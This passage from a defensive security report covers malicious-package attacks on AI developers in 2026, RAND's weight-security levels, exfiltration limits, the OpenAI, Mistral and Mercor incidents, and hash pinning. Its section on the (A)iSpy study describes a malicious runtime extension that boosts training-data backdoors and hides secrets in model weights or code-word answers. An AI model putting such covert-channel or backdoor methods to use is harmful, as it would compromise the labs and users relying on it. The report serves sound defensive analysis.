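| Malicious code runs | Reviewing packages before anyone installs them | A new release of a package the laboratory already trusts |
| The machine or a credential can read the weights | Separate accounts for weights, encrypted storage, confidential computing | Code inside the program that runs the model |
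| The data can leave | Approved network destinations only, limits on outgoing bandwidth | Small secrets, uploads to an approved service |
| Nobody stops it in time | Monitoring, environments deleted after each job | A fast connection |

Malicious code on an infected machine can read the weights and send them out directly, or it can steal a cloud key that lets the attacker download them from storage on another computer. Network limits on the infected machine don't stop an attacker from using a stolen key elsewhere, so the storage also has to refuse requests from outside the laboratory's network.

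### RAND's security levels

The usual framework for this problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. Each level also includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The table gives the measures that matter most for malicious packages.

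| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that bear on packages |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check the reputation of software before adopting it |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Keep weights on servers only, encrypt them and track copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Let people use weights only through restricted interfaces, with very little outside code near them |
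| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level groups | Limit outgoing data in hardware, use confidential computing, run only approved applications |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the network and use software built in-house or by an exceptionally reliable source |

Most of the package attacks of 2026 were untargeted attacks by capable hacking groups, a category that RAND says SL2 should stop. SL1's reputation check would not have helped, because LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning had good reputations when intruders published under their names. SL2 is more useful because it keeps weights off laptops. It also requires people to confirm access to the weights with a hardware security key from inside the organisation's network, which a thief who had copied only a token could not do.

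SL4 requires all software to meet level 3 of SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built. RAND warns that this is far from a guarantee, because the record does not cover a program's dependencies or rule out malicious source code. TanStack's malicious releases, for example, carried valid attestations. RAND also expects that popular machine learning platforms would fail the strict review that SL4 requires, because they have so many dependencies. A laboratory would have to do a lot of work to secure them, or build its own.

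### Keeping the weights out of reach

Most experiments don't require a personal copy of the laboratory's best model. A researcher can work from an everyday account that has no permission to read the weights, and send experiments to a service that runs the model under a separate account and returns the results. Malware on the researcher's laptop can then steal everything in the everyday account and still not reach the weights.

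The malware can still send requests as the researcher, so the service must limit what it returns. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a given position, which a thief could call repeatedly to copy all the weights. A function that runs the model with any scoring rule the user supplies has the same weakness. Much existing software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights, so it doesn't meet the SL3 standard. RAND suggests that people who need such tools work on a computer with no network connection.

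RAND also suggests capping the number of people with each kind of access to the weights: 100 for running their own code under an output limit, 50 for working on an isolated network and 20 for making copies. The experts disagreed sharply about these caps. Some said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

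Encrypted storage protects the weights from someone who steals a disk or copies a file without its key, but not from malware on a machine that can fetch the key, because the weights have to be decrypted before the model can run.

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The processor sets aside an area of memory that the rest of the machine, including its administrator, cannot read.
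2. It signs a report containing a hash of the code loaded there.
3. A key server checks the hash against a list of approved programs and releases the decryption key only if it matches.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and returns only the model's answers.

If a malicious release arrived through pip after the laboratory had approved the program, the program's hash would change and the key server would not release the key. This works only if the approved program cannot load more packages after the check. RAND therefore says that the protected area should run only audited, signed code, a requirement that is again hard to meet for software with hundreds of dependencies.

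The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in 2024 it was not ready for production use on graphics processors. It has progressed since, but Nvidia's Blackwell processors still depend on the host's central processor to isolate memory and verify code, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Commercial products also do not claim to withstand physical attacks. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts in the field ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the work that remains, and tamper-proof hardware modules for storing weights eighth.

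### How long the copying takes

A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each is 1 terabyte. Sending it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. The thief may not need all of this data. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, which would halve the size in this example.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
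|---|---|---|---|
| The most torchtriton could take from a home directory | 0.1 GB | 8 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each | 35 GB | 47 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits each | 500 GB | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters at 1 byte each | 1 TB | 22 hours | 13 minutes |

These are minimum times. Disks, shared connections and the receiving computer can all slow a transfer down.

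The limits that PyTorch reported for torchtriton, 1,000 files of under 99,999 bytes each, come to just under 0.1 GB. That is enough for a thief to take thousands of keys, but it is only a ten-thousandth of the size of the trillion-parameter model. The program's method of sending data would also have been too slow for a model that large. It hid the data in DNS lookups, and a DNS name can have at most 253 characters, so sending 0.1 GB takes at least 400,000 lookups and sending 1 TB takes at least 4 billion. At 1,000 lookups a second, sending 1 TB would take more than six weeks.

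A 22-hour transfer suits a patient attacker who wants one particular model and expects the traffic to go unnoticed overnight, but not a criminal group collecting whatever it can from thousands of machines before someone reports the attack.

Almost any attacker who reaches a well-connected cluster node or cloud server would have time for a thirteen-minute transfer. In the second attack on LiteLLM, on 21 October 2026, the company learned of the malicious version 1.107.0 more than an hour after its publication, and such a transfer could have finished by then. Removing a package from PyPI does not interrupt a transfer, because the malware is already running on the victim's machine.

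Smaller models are much harder to protect by limiting outgoing data. At four bits per weight, an attacker could copy out a 70-billion-parameter model over an ordinary office connection in about an hour. RAND acknowledges that these limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous enough to need protection.

### Limiting what can leave

The simplest network barrier is a list of approved destinations. A cluster node might be allowed to contact only the laboratory's storage and internal package index. Malware that tried to send data to an attacker's own server would fail, as would most of the malware used in 2026.

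The list of allowed sites has to be short to be useful. A network that allows GitHub would have let through the Trivy malware's fallback uploads to the victim's own GitHub account, and one that allows uploads to Hugging Face would let a thief send weights to another account there. Many researchers need both sites, but they can often download through an internal mirror and upload through a separate, monitored service.

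Limiting the volume of outgoing data helps even when the destination is approved. At SL4, RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with low-bandwidth cables, so that malware with full control of the computer cannot remove it. The suggested limit is about 5% of the size of the weights per year, across all connections. For a 1 TB model that is 50 GB a year, so copying the whole model would take 20 years.

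RAND recommends setting such limits as if a model's useful size were at least ten times smaller than its real size. A thief could shrink the weights by rounding them, and might also get dangerous capabilities from part of a model, such as a quarter of its weights, if different parts specialise in different inputs. For the 1 TB model, a thief would then need 0.1 TB, which would take two years at 50 GB a year.

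The experts argued heatedly about these limits, partly because a public service has to send out far more data than a researcher does. Spread evenly over a year, 50 GB is about 1,600 bytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token (the pieces of words that language models produce), that is about 400 tokens a second, enough for perhaps ten people reading answers at the same time. A researcher who needs test scores would hardly notice the limit, but a public service could not run under it. A company could spread its service over many sites, each with its own limit, but an attacker who got into all of them could combine their allowances.

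A malicious package makes it more likely that many researchers' output quotas will be combined to steal model weights. One option RAND gives for SL3 lets approved researchers run any code next to the weights, with an output quota of 1 GB a month each and a cap of, say, 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than 80 years to copy 1 TB. But if all 50 researchers used the same infected package, it could hide pieces of the weights in everyone's results, using 50 GB of quota a month. It could copy 1 TB in 20 months, or a useful tenth of the model in two. The quota therefore needs an overall limit as well as a limit for each person.

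At SL5, RAND relies more on human review than on volume limits. Up to 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network, 12 times the SL4 allowance for a 1 TB model, but several people must review and approve each transfer. Production models are an exception and would run inside specialised tamper-proof hardware that does not yet exist.

### Noticing the theft in time

Theft of weights is easier to detect than theft of credentials because weights are much larger. If a machine that normally sends out a few megabytes a day sends 100 GB, that is easy to spot if somebody has set up an alert. The alert also has to cut the connection automatically, since 13 minutes is too short for most teams to wake somebody up and decide what to do.

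RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody has a reason to use, with an alert if anything opens it. Many of the experts thought such traps were ineffective. At SL4, the laboratory should test its isolation by placing software next to the weights that constantly tries to contact the internet. One expert said that isolated government networks for secret material, which run similar tests, accidentally connected to the outside about 300 times a year.

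Deleting an environment after each job removes startup hooks and background processes and interrupts slow transfers. In an eight-hour job at 100 megabits a second, malware could send 360 GB, or about a third of the 1 TB model. If the next job installs the same infected package, the malware can resume the transfer, so the laboratory also has to build the new environment from versions it has checked. Deletion does not stop a transfer that finishes within one job, or an attacker who is already using a stolen credential elsewhere.

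Barriers can also fail together. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail. A monitoring program that runs on the same machine and under the same account as the training job does not count as a second layer, because malware in the job could switch it off. Security tools can bring in malware too, as Trivy probably did at LiteLLM.

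### Malicious code inside the process that runs the model

Some packages need access to a model's weights to work. Machine learning runtimes, the programs that carry out a model's calculations, accept extensions that add support for new hardware or speed up operations. These extensions read and write the model's numbers directly in memory because copying them elsewhere would be too slow.

In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied what a malicious extension could do from this position. They assumed that a researcher installs it as an ordinary package, perhaps because its name resembles a real package's, and that it runs with the researcher's normal permissions. Its access depends on the runtime and is widest when a model trains in Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, while a plugin for Nvidia's TensorRT can read only the inputs it declares.

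In the first experiment, the extension made it easier to plant a backdoor, which causes a model to misclassify any image containing the attacker's chosen trigger. The attacker adds a few altered images with an invisible mark to the training data. When the extension detects the mark, it shows those images to the model repeatedly and increases their influence. On a standard set of small images, with 0.5% of the training images altered, two known backdoor methods worked 0.9% and 10.1% of the time without the extension. With it, they worked more than 97% of the time, even when the attacker altered only one image. The experiment used image classifiers much smaller than a frontier language model.

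In the second experiment, the extension stole the settings used to train language models, such as the learning rate and batch size. It hid them in tiny changes to the finished weights, where an attacker could read them if the developer published the model. It could also train the model to answer certain innocent-looking questions with code words that revealed them. Both methods recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations of model and data set. Finding good settings for a 7-billion-parameter model by trial and error can take up to 20 days on a graphics processor, according to Rahaman and colleagues.

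The extension did not steal weights, although it could have read those within its reach. Rahaman and colleagues designed it to avoid network connections, which they expected network controls to catch. Hiding data in the model's own output avoids those controls, but the hidden settings amount to only a few dozen bits, while a 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits. The practical danger is that such a channel could carry a small secret. The method can hide any string of bits in weights, so it could in principle carry the 256-bit key that decrypts another model's weights.

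Five malware scanners raised no alarm about the extension. This is limited evidence that it is hard to detect, because the scanners had no rules for this type of program and could get them once somebody knows what to look for. Signed packages and attestations would not help, just as they did not help at TanStack. Confidential computing would not help either if the laboratory had approved the extension as part of the protected program.

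Limits on outgoing data protect weights only because weights are large. Some of the techniques behind AI systems fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so these limits do little to protect them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to these techniques and recommends dividing knowledge of them between teams, so that a break-in at one exposes only part of it. A malicious package on one researcher's machine should then be able to reach only that researcher's project.

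### Moving towards SL5

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, aims to make it available to AI laboratories by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, would put the weights in enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that is itself cut off from the internet. Only tested and signed code could run inside an enclave, and AI models would run their experiments outside it.

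A physical limit on bandwidth would prevent the weights from leaving an enclave even if the other measures failed. People would have to carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. They also describe an attack that current processors cannot prevent, in which malicious code gets the weights out by combining several operations that are each permitted.

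AI companies have adopted some of the easier measures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had begun limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights, and that access to the weights required approval from two people. It said these measures were aimed mainly at non-state attackers. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at about SL3 overall, though this is a commentator's estimate, not an audit result. RAND accepts that companies cannot publish everything about their defences, which leaves outsiders with few ways to check such claims.

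### Who would want the weights

The groups behind the package attacks of 2026 mostly wanted things they could use or sell quickly, such as cloud keys, access to AI models and cryptocurrency. Weights are less convenient because a criminal would have to rent enough graphics processors to hold the model, although RAND estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A stolen API key gives immediate access to a similar model, though the provider applies its safeguards and keeps records. Criminals could still use unreleased weights for extortion, since a company would find it hard to ignore a threat to publish them.

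A state has more reason to want the weights themselves. It could run the model in secret, remove its safeguards and study how it works. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Such an attacker could get in through a malicious package and would have good reason to avoid detection. It might write code that activates only on one laboratory's machines, which would be much harder to discover than malware that steals from everyone who installs it.

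The two types of attacker can overlap. Criminals sell what they steal, so a state could buy a laboratory's cloud key from a broker like the one SOCRadar saw offering TeamPCP's data. AI may also reduce the difference in skill between them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a US national effort to reach that level, Nevo expects AI models to make less well-funded attackers increasingly capable.

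The published accounts of the torchtriton, LiteLLM and agent-framework attacks describe stolen credentials but report no theft of a frontier model's weights. Mistral, which develops its own models, found no effect on its wider infrastructure after the attack on its package. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The cases were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and neither leak required a malicious package. LLaMA's weights appeared online after Meta gave them to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked its model.

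The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND points out that the public learns of only some attacks, and that most long-running break-ins by skilled groups go undiscovered for years. A laboratory that kept no record of its outgoing traffic might never learn that someone had copied its weights.

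## What package attacks did to AI developers and their suppliers

In 2026, hijacked packages led to security incidents at OpenAI, Mistral and Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI laboratories. None of the three reported stolen model weights. Intruders stole some credentials from OpenAI and got into Mistral's source code. The Mercor breach may have exposed how several competing laboratories train their models. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies or from criminals trying to sell the data.

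### OpenAI and Axios

On 31 March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group, so it was probably separate from TeamPCP's campaign.

According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), a GitHub workflow that the company uses to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. OpenAI blamed the workflow's settings, which identified a step by a movable tag instead of a commit hash and set no minimum age for new packages.

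The workflow had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign the Mac versions of ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its browser Atlas. A thief could use it to sign malware so that it looked like OpenAI's software. OpenAI inferred that the malicious code had probably not copied the certificate, partly from when the code ran and when the job received the certificate. It sensibly treated the certificate as stolen anyway.

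OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, issued a new certificate and published new versions of its Mac applications. It checked every notarisation (Apple's automated approval of an application) that involved the old certificate and found nothing unexpected. It waited until 8 May to revoke the old certificate, because revoking it sooner might have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine OpenAI applications. In the meantime, it worked with Apple to stop new notarisations under the old certificate, so that macOS would block a newly made counterfeit unless the user overrode the warning.

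OpenAI was one of many victims. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Huntress found signs of the Axios malware on 135 machines.

### OpenAI and TanStack

OpenAI's new certificate lasted little more than a month. On 11 May, attackers published malicious TanStack packages through the project's own release pipeline, and the malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers. The malware then reached some of the internal code repositories those employees could access, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

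OpenAI says the attackers took "only limited credential material" from these repositories and no other information or code. It doesn't say which credentials. The repositories included signing certificates, and OpenAI says its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android "were impacted", which could mean that the attackers copied the keys or only that they could have.

OpenAI isolated the two computers, ended the employees' sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the deployment of new code. It also replaced its certificates, and Mac users had until 12 June to install another update.

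Removing the malicious package would not have been enough to clean the computers. According to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*, the malware also added itself to the settings of Claude Code and to the tasks that the code editor VS Code starts automatically, so it would run again when the developer next opened either tool.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI began deploying a setting that makes the package installer refuse very new releases, but the two infected computers did not have it yet. OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the download, which is credible because the malicious versions were available for only a few hours. The same programme included software to validate where new packages come from, but this probably would not have helped because the malicious TanStack packages carried valid attestations.

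The TanStack attack came almost six weeks after the Axios attack. Companies normally roll out new settings in stages because the changes can break people's work, but OpenAI could have started with the people whose accounts gave access to signing certificates.

### Mistral

The TanStack malware also reached a developer's device at Mistral, and malicious versions of the company's own packages followed within hours. Mistral's two accounts of the damage are hard to reconcile. In its security advisory, Mistral reports one affected device and "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". But TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that Mistral told the press attackers had compromised a company system for managing code, which the advisory doesn't mention.

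Both statements could be true if Mistral keeps its code with an outside service such as GitHub and doesn't count that service as its own infrastructure. But a customer who read only the advisory would not have learned that intruders had reached Mistral's source code.

Clubic reports that a Mistral spokesperson said the intrusion into the company's code system was brief, happened on 12 May and affected only non-critical repositories. Mistral also told the press that the attackers had not compromised its hosted services, the user data it manages or its research and testing environments.

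TeamPCP claimed to have much more, about 450 private repositories totalling 5 GB, and asked $25,000 for them. It also offered them to Mistral, and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought them within a week. The archive names in the advertisement suggest code for running and fine-tuning models, tools for finance and law, and a tender involving the drug company Pfizer. The attackers also supplied an extract of code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing.

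Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reported that no public evidence at the time confirmed the repositories were authentic. Even if they were, 5 GB is too small to hold the weights of a large model.

On 17 September, somebody advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum again. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) found that the code on offer looked a lot like the material from May. If the seller was reselling that material, Mistral's denial would be accurate and the code could still be genuine. Files with changes made after May would point to a second theft.

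Malware in the Python package `mistralai` exposed Mistral's customers to credential theft. If its main server was unavailable, the malware would search public GitHub commit messages for a new address signed by the attackers. The Hacker News reports that on machines that appeared to be in Israel or Iran, the malware had a one-in-six chance of playing audio at full volume and deleting every file it could. Mistral told customers to check their private mirrors, caches and container images as well as their installed packages.

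### Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, which have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By early April 2026, Mercor had confirmed a security incident and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the March attack on LiteLLM, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. A different group, Lapsus$, said it had Mercor's data. Nolan wrote that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had got the data, though Wiz's researchers believed that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$.

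Mercor had not confirmed what the thieves took. Lapsus$ claimed up to 4 TB and published samples that seemed to include Slack data, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives this breakdown, from court filings and the hackers' claims:

| Claimed data | Size |
|---|---|
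| Source code | 939 GB |
| User database | 211 GB |
| Video interviews and identity documents | About 3 TB |

The Next Web also writes that Mercor "found" the breach had exposed about 4 TB, but this doesn't match the sources it cites for the breakdown. The figure appears to have come from Lapsus$.

The total size of the claimed data is a poor measure of the harm to AI companies, since nearly three quarters of it is video and identity documents. The more sensitive material would be instructions for choosing and labelling training data, which could fit into a few megabytes and show how a laboratory trains its models. Wired reported that the breach might have exposed such details for several of Mercor's customers. Better package security at those laboratories would not have prevented the exposure, because the information was on a supplier's systems.

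Copying 4 TB would take almost four days at 100 megabits a second, or just under an hour at 10 gigabits. Mercor should be able to check the claim if it kept records of its outgoing traffic.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. A spokesperson later confirmed the pause and said Meta was investigating. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, and said its users' data was unaffected, according to Benzinga. Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April.

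### The lawsuits against Mercor

Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April. HR Dive found at least four class actions in the federal court for the Northern District of California that month. By 23 April the total was at least seven, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The plaintiffs in one case allege that the breach put more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft.

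The plaintiffs say the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Some of their complaints go beyond the breach, including allegations that Mercor used recorded job interviews to train AI models and monitored contractors' computers for its clients. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits.

A Texas case also names Berrie AI, which makes LiteLLM, and the compliance company Delve Technologies as defendants, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The case could test whether the maker of a hijacked package owes anything to people who never installed it but lost data because a company they worked for did.

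These court filings are weak evidence of what happened. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm that filed one of the suits, says only that the theft was "reportedly" several terabytes. The Next Web reports that another complaint dates the LiteLLM incident to 27 March, three days after the malicious releases appeared. When news stories and complaints cite each other, a single claim by the thieves can seem to have several independent sources.

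### How many organisations the campaign reached

Mercor's was the first confirmed disclosure by a victim of TeamPCP's campaign, according to Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*. Estimates of how many others there were vary because people counted different things:

| Who estimated | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, via Hartman | Online software environments | More than 1,000 |
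| Mercor | Companies affected through LiteLLM | "Thousands" |
| CloudSEK | Organisations linked to stolen credentials | More than 2,500 |
| Australian Federal Police | Organisations hit by the whole campaign | More than 1,000 |

The Australian figure comes from Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). The police also estimated that the campaign had stolen over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 GB of data, and that repairs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars worldwide.

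The amount of data Lapsus$ claimed was stolen from Mercor alone is 13 times the police figure for stolen data. Both figures could be right, because the police gave a minimum and may have counted only what TeamPCP's malware collected, not what other groups later took with the stolen keys. Lapsus$ may also have exaggerated.

### Arrests and later attacks

On 26 August, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, and charged them with a total of 14 offences. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and received cryptocurrency for their work, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). No court had ruled on the charges when the reports appeared.

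The arrests could not remove TeamPCP's tools from circulation, because in May the group had released its worm for free and offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency in a contest to compromise open-source packages with it. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, said TeamPCP was "not especially sophisticated" and was dangerous mainly because it quickly adopted other people's methods. Other criminals can also adopt existing methods quickly.

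On 8 October, an attacker published a malicious version of an npm package from Tensorlake, whose platform runs AI agents and the code they write in isolated environments. Installing the package immediately ran the malware on the developer's own machine, outside those environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers detected it about 11 minutes after publication. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 in 11 minutes, so there may have been few victims.

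Revoking a GitHub token stolen by the Tensorlake malware could also, under some circumstances, trigger code that wiped the user's home directory, where many researchers keep unfinished work. A victim can avoid this by shutting down the infected machine before revoking the token, then recovering the files without starting its operating system.

The second attack on LiteLLM came on 21 October. Martin (2026) wrote in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attack was believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but this estimate seems to rest on Wiz's download count, which probably overstates the number of victims.

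### What company statements cannot settle

Two days after the TanStack attack, OpenAI reported that it had found no evidence of harm to its production systems or intellectual property. How much outsiders can conclude from this depends on what OpenAI's logs recorded and how far its investigation had got. A forensics firm helped with the investigation, but OpenAI reported the conclusions itself.

Victims can remain unaware of a theft for months. On 16 September, the security company CrowdSec (2026) learned from an outsider that its private source code had leaked in May. It confirmed the leak and said that no client data was involved. TanStack also learned of its compromise from outsiders. Help Net Security credits three security companies with catching the malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework.

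Companies also describe the damage themselves, and they have reason to understate it. Mistral called the affected repositories "non-critical", but code for billing and customer accounts could help an attacker find flaws in a live service. TeamPCP had reason to exaggerate what it took, because a larger haul is worth more to a buyer.

Mistral could check the thieves' claims more easily than outsiders could. Git identifies each recorded change by a hash that depends on the files and their history. If the thieves' copies include that history, Mistral can compare the hashes with its own. Outsiders don't have the originals, so they have to rely on what Mistral reports or the thieves publish.

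Independent checks can contradict a company's account. Kevin Beaumont, for example, found that keys from the March archive still worked after their owner said it had replaced them. The lawsuits against Mercor may provide another check, since American courts can order a defendant to hand over internal records, but many such cases settle before much of that evidence becomes public.

The known cases are probably not typical. Mistral had to warn people about its own malicious packages, OpenAI had to explain why Mac users needed new versions, and Lapsus$ was publicly advertising Mercor's data. A laboratory would have had much less reason to disclose the theft of a researcher's cloud keys if no public packages were involved and the thief did not publicize it.

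## Lock files and hash pinning

Most of the malicious releases of 2026 spread because an installer normally fetches the newest version that a requirement allows. A researcher can prevent this by pinning the package, or naming the exact version to install. A lock file pins every package in an environment, including transitive dependencies, and usually records a hash of each file. With hash pinning, the installer refuses any file whose hash differs from the recorded one.

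### One requirement, written three ways

A researcher who built a new environment at noon UTC on 24 March 2026, while both malicious versions of LiteLLM were on PyPI, could have installed one of them, depending on how they had written the requirement.

| Requirement | What pip installed |
|---|---|
| `litellm>=1.80` | 1.82.8, which was malicious |
| `litellm==1.82.6` | 1.82.6, which was clean |
| `litellm==1.82.6` with a recorded hash | 1.82.6, after checking that the file matched |

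With the version range, an install in the first 13 minutes of the attack would have fetched 1.82.7 instead. An upper limit such as `<2` would not have helped, because the attackers chose version numbers just above the latest genuine one.

Hash pinning helps when someone offers a different file under the same version number, for example on a second index or a tampered mirror. It made no difference that day because the attackers published new versions and left the old ones unchanged.

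The usual hash is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. After the attack, LiteLLM published hashes of the versions it had checked, and the one for 1.82.6 begins `164a3ef3e19f309e`.

### How pip checks a hash

According to pip's *Secure installs*, pip checks hashes against those in the user's requirements file. From start to finish, the process works like this:

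1. Somebody runs a tool such as `pip-compile --generate-hashes`. It works out the full dependency tree and writes down the exact version of every package and the hashes of its files.
2. When pip finds a hash on any line of the file, it requires one for every package. It stops with an error if a dependency is missing from the file, has no hash or is listed with a version range.
3. Pip downloads each file and calculates its hash.
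4. If the hash matches a recorded one, pip goes on to install the package, building it first if necessary. If not, pip refuses the file and the install fails.

PyPI also supplies a hash with each download link, but pip uses it only to detect damaged downloads. An attacker who replaced a file on an index could replace the index's hash too, so only a hash stored on the user's side protects against tampering.

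The hashed line for LiteLLM would not install anything by itself, because pip would reject the first dependency without a hash. The file has to list and hash LiteLLM's whole dependency tree. When Willison locked just two packages, Datasette and LLM, the resulting file was 519 lines long.

A typical release includes several files, such as wheels for Windows and Linux and a source distribution. The requirements file can hold a hash for each, and pip accepts a file that matches any of them. Pip's maintainers recommend using `--only-binary :all:` alongside the hashes, because a source build may fetch build tools that the requirements file doesn't list.

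pip checks hashes only if it finds at least one, so it doesn't warn people who forget to record them. The `--require-hashes` option always turns the check on, which is useful in scripts that set up cluster nodes.

PyPI points out that `pip freeze`, which lists installed packages and their versions, does not make a lock file, because it leaves out the hashes. The list can also include software the project doesn't need. For example, *The Prevalence of Code Smells in Machine Learning projects* found that the requirements of a DeepMind research project on side effects included a YouTube downloader and parts of the author's operating system.

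### What an exact version leaves open

Pinning one package does not pin the packages it depends on. A researcher who pinned DSPy but not LiteLLM could still have received the malicious version of LiteLLM, since 88% of the packages that directly depend on LiteLLM allowed that version.

He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, simulated a year of updates to a large sample of JavaScript projects. Pinning only direct dependencies increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with 498 or more dependencies, including transitive ones. Such projects made up 26% of the GitHub projects in the sample. The increase came from the way npm resolves dependencies, which can leave several versions of a package installed side by side. pip installs only one version per environment, so pinning may not do the same harm in Python, but unpinned transitive dependencies remain a problem in both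 languages.

A lock file records versions for the whole dependency tree, but it only protects people who install from it. If someone installs a research project by name from PyPI instead of cloning the repository and using its lock file, the installer chooses the dependency versions anew. Hao He and colleagues estimated that malicious updates would spread nearly 30% less on npm if 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies. The reduction could reach 75% if packages could pass their entire pinned trees on to their users, which npm does not allow.

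The other weakness of pinning an exact version is that a release can gain files after publication. Since January 2015, PyPI has blocked the reuse of filenames, even after the original file is deleted, so nobody can swap an existing file for another (Stufft, 2015, *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*). But a project could add a new file to an old release, such as a wheel for another platform, and pip prefers a wheel made for the user's exact platform to a general one. The thief who held LiteLLM's publishing token in March could have added a malicious wheel to 1.82.6, and people who had pinned that version without a hash might have installed it.

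PyPI closed most of this gap in July 2026. It now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to its *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). PyPI knew of no attack that had used the method, and thought attackers had not realised it was possible.

PyPI's developers discussed restricting new files on old releases in January 2024, but the idea stalled because some projects add wheels to old releases when a new version of Python comes out. They took it up again after the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks. A database query in the discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* showed that, since the start of 2025, 1,295 projects had added a file to a release at least 14 days old. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added a wheel for Python 3.14 that late. Those projects now have to publish a new version instead, which seems a small burden.

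The rule does not protect a release in its first 14 days, when the thief can still add files, and it applies only to PyPI and its test server. PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because there is no agreed way for an installer to check whether a release is closed. A recorded hash protects against added files from the first day, on any index.

### What a hash cannot prove

A matching hash shows that a file is the same one somebody recorded earlier, not that it is safe. *What we are changing after October 21* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) reports that in October LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. Everyone who downloaded a given file of that release got the same bytes, so a hash recorded on the day of the release would have matched.

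A lock file made while a bad release is live therefore records that release, but updates are much rarer than installs. If the laboratory that makes 50 fresh installs a week switches to a lock file that it updates once a week, at a random time, its chance of picking up a malicious version that stays up for one hour falls from about 26% to 0.6%.

If the update falls within that hour, the lock file directs every machine to the malicious version. Installs from PyPI fail once PyPI removes the file, which alerts people to the problem. But a machine with a cached copy, or a laboratory with its own mirror, could keep installing the file, and it would pass the hash check each time.

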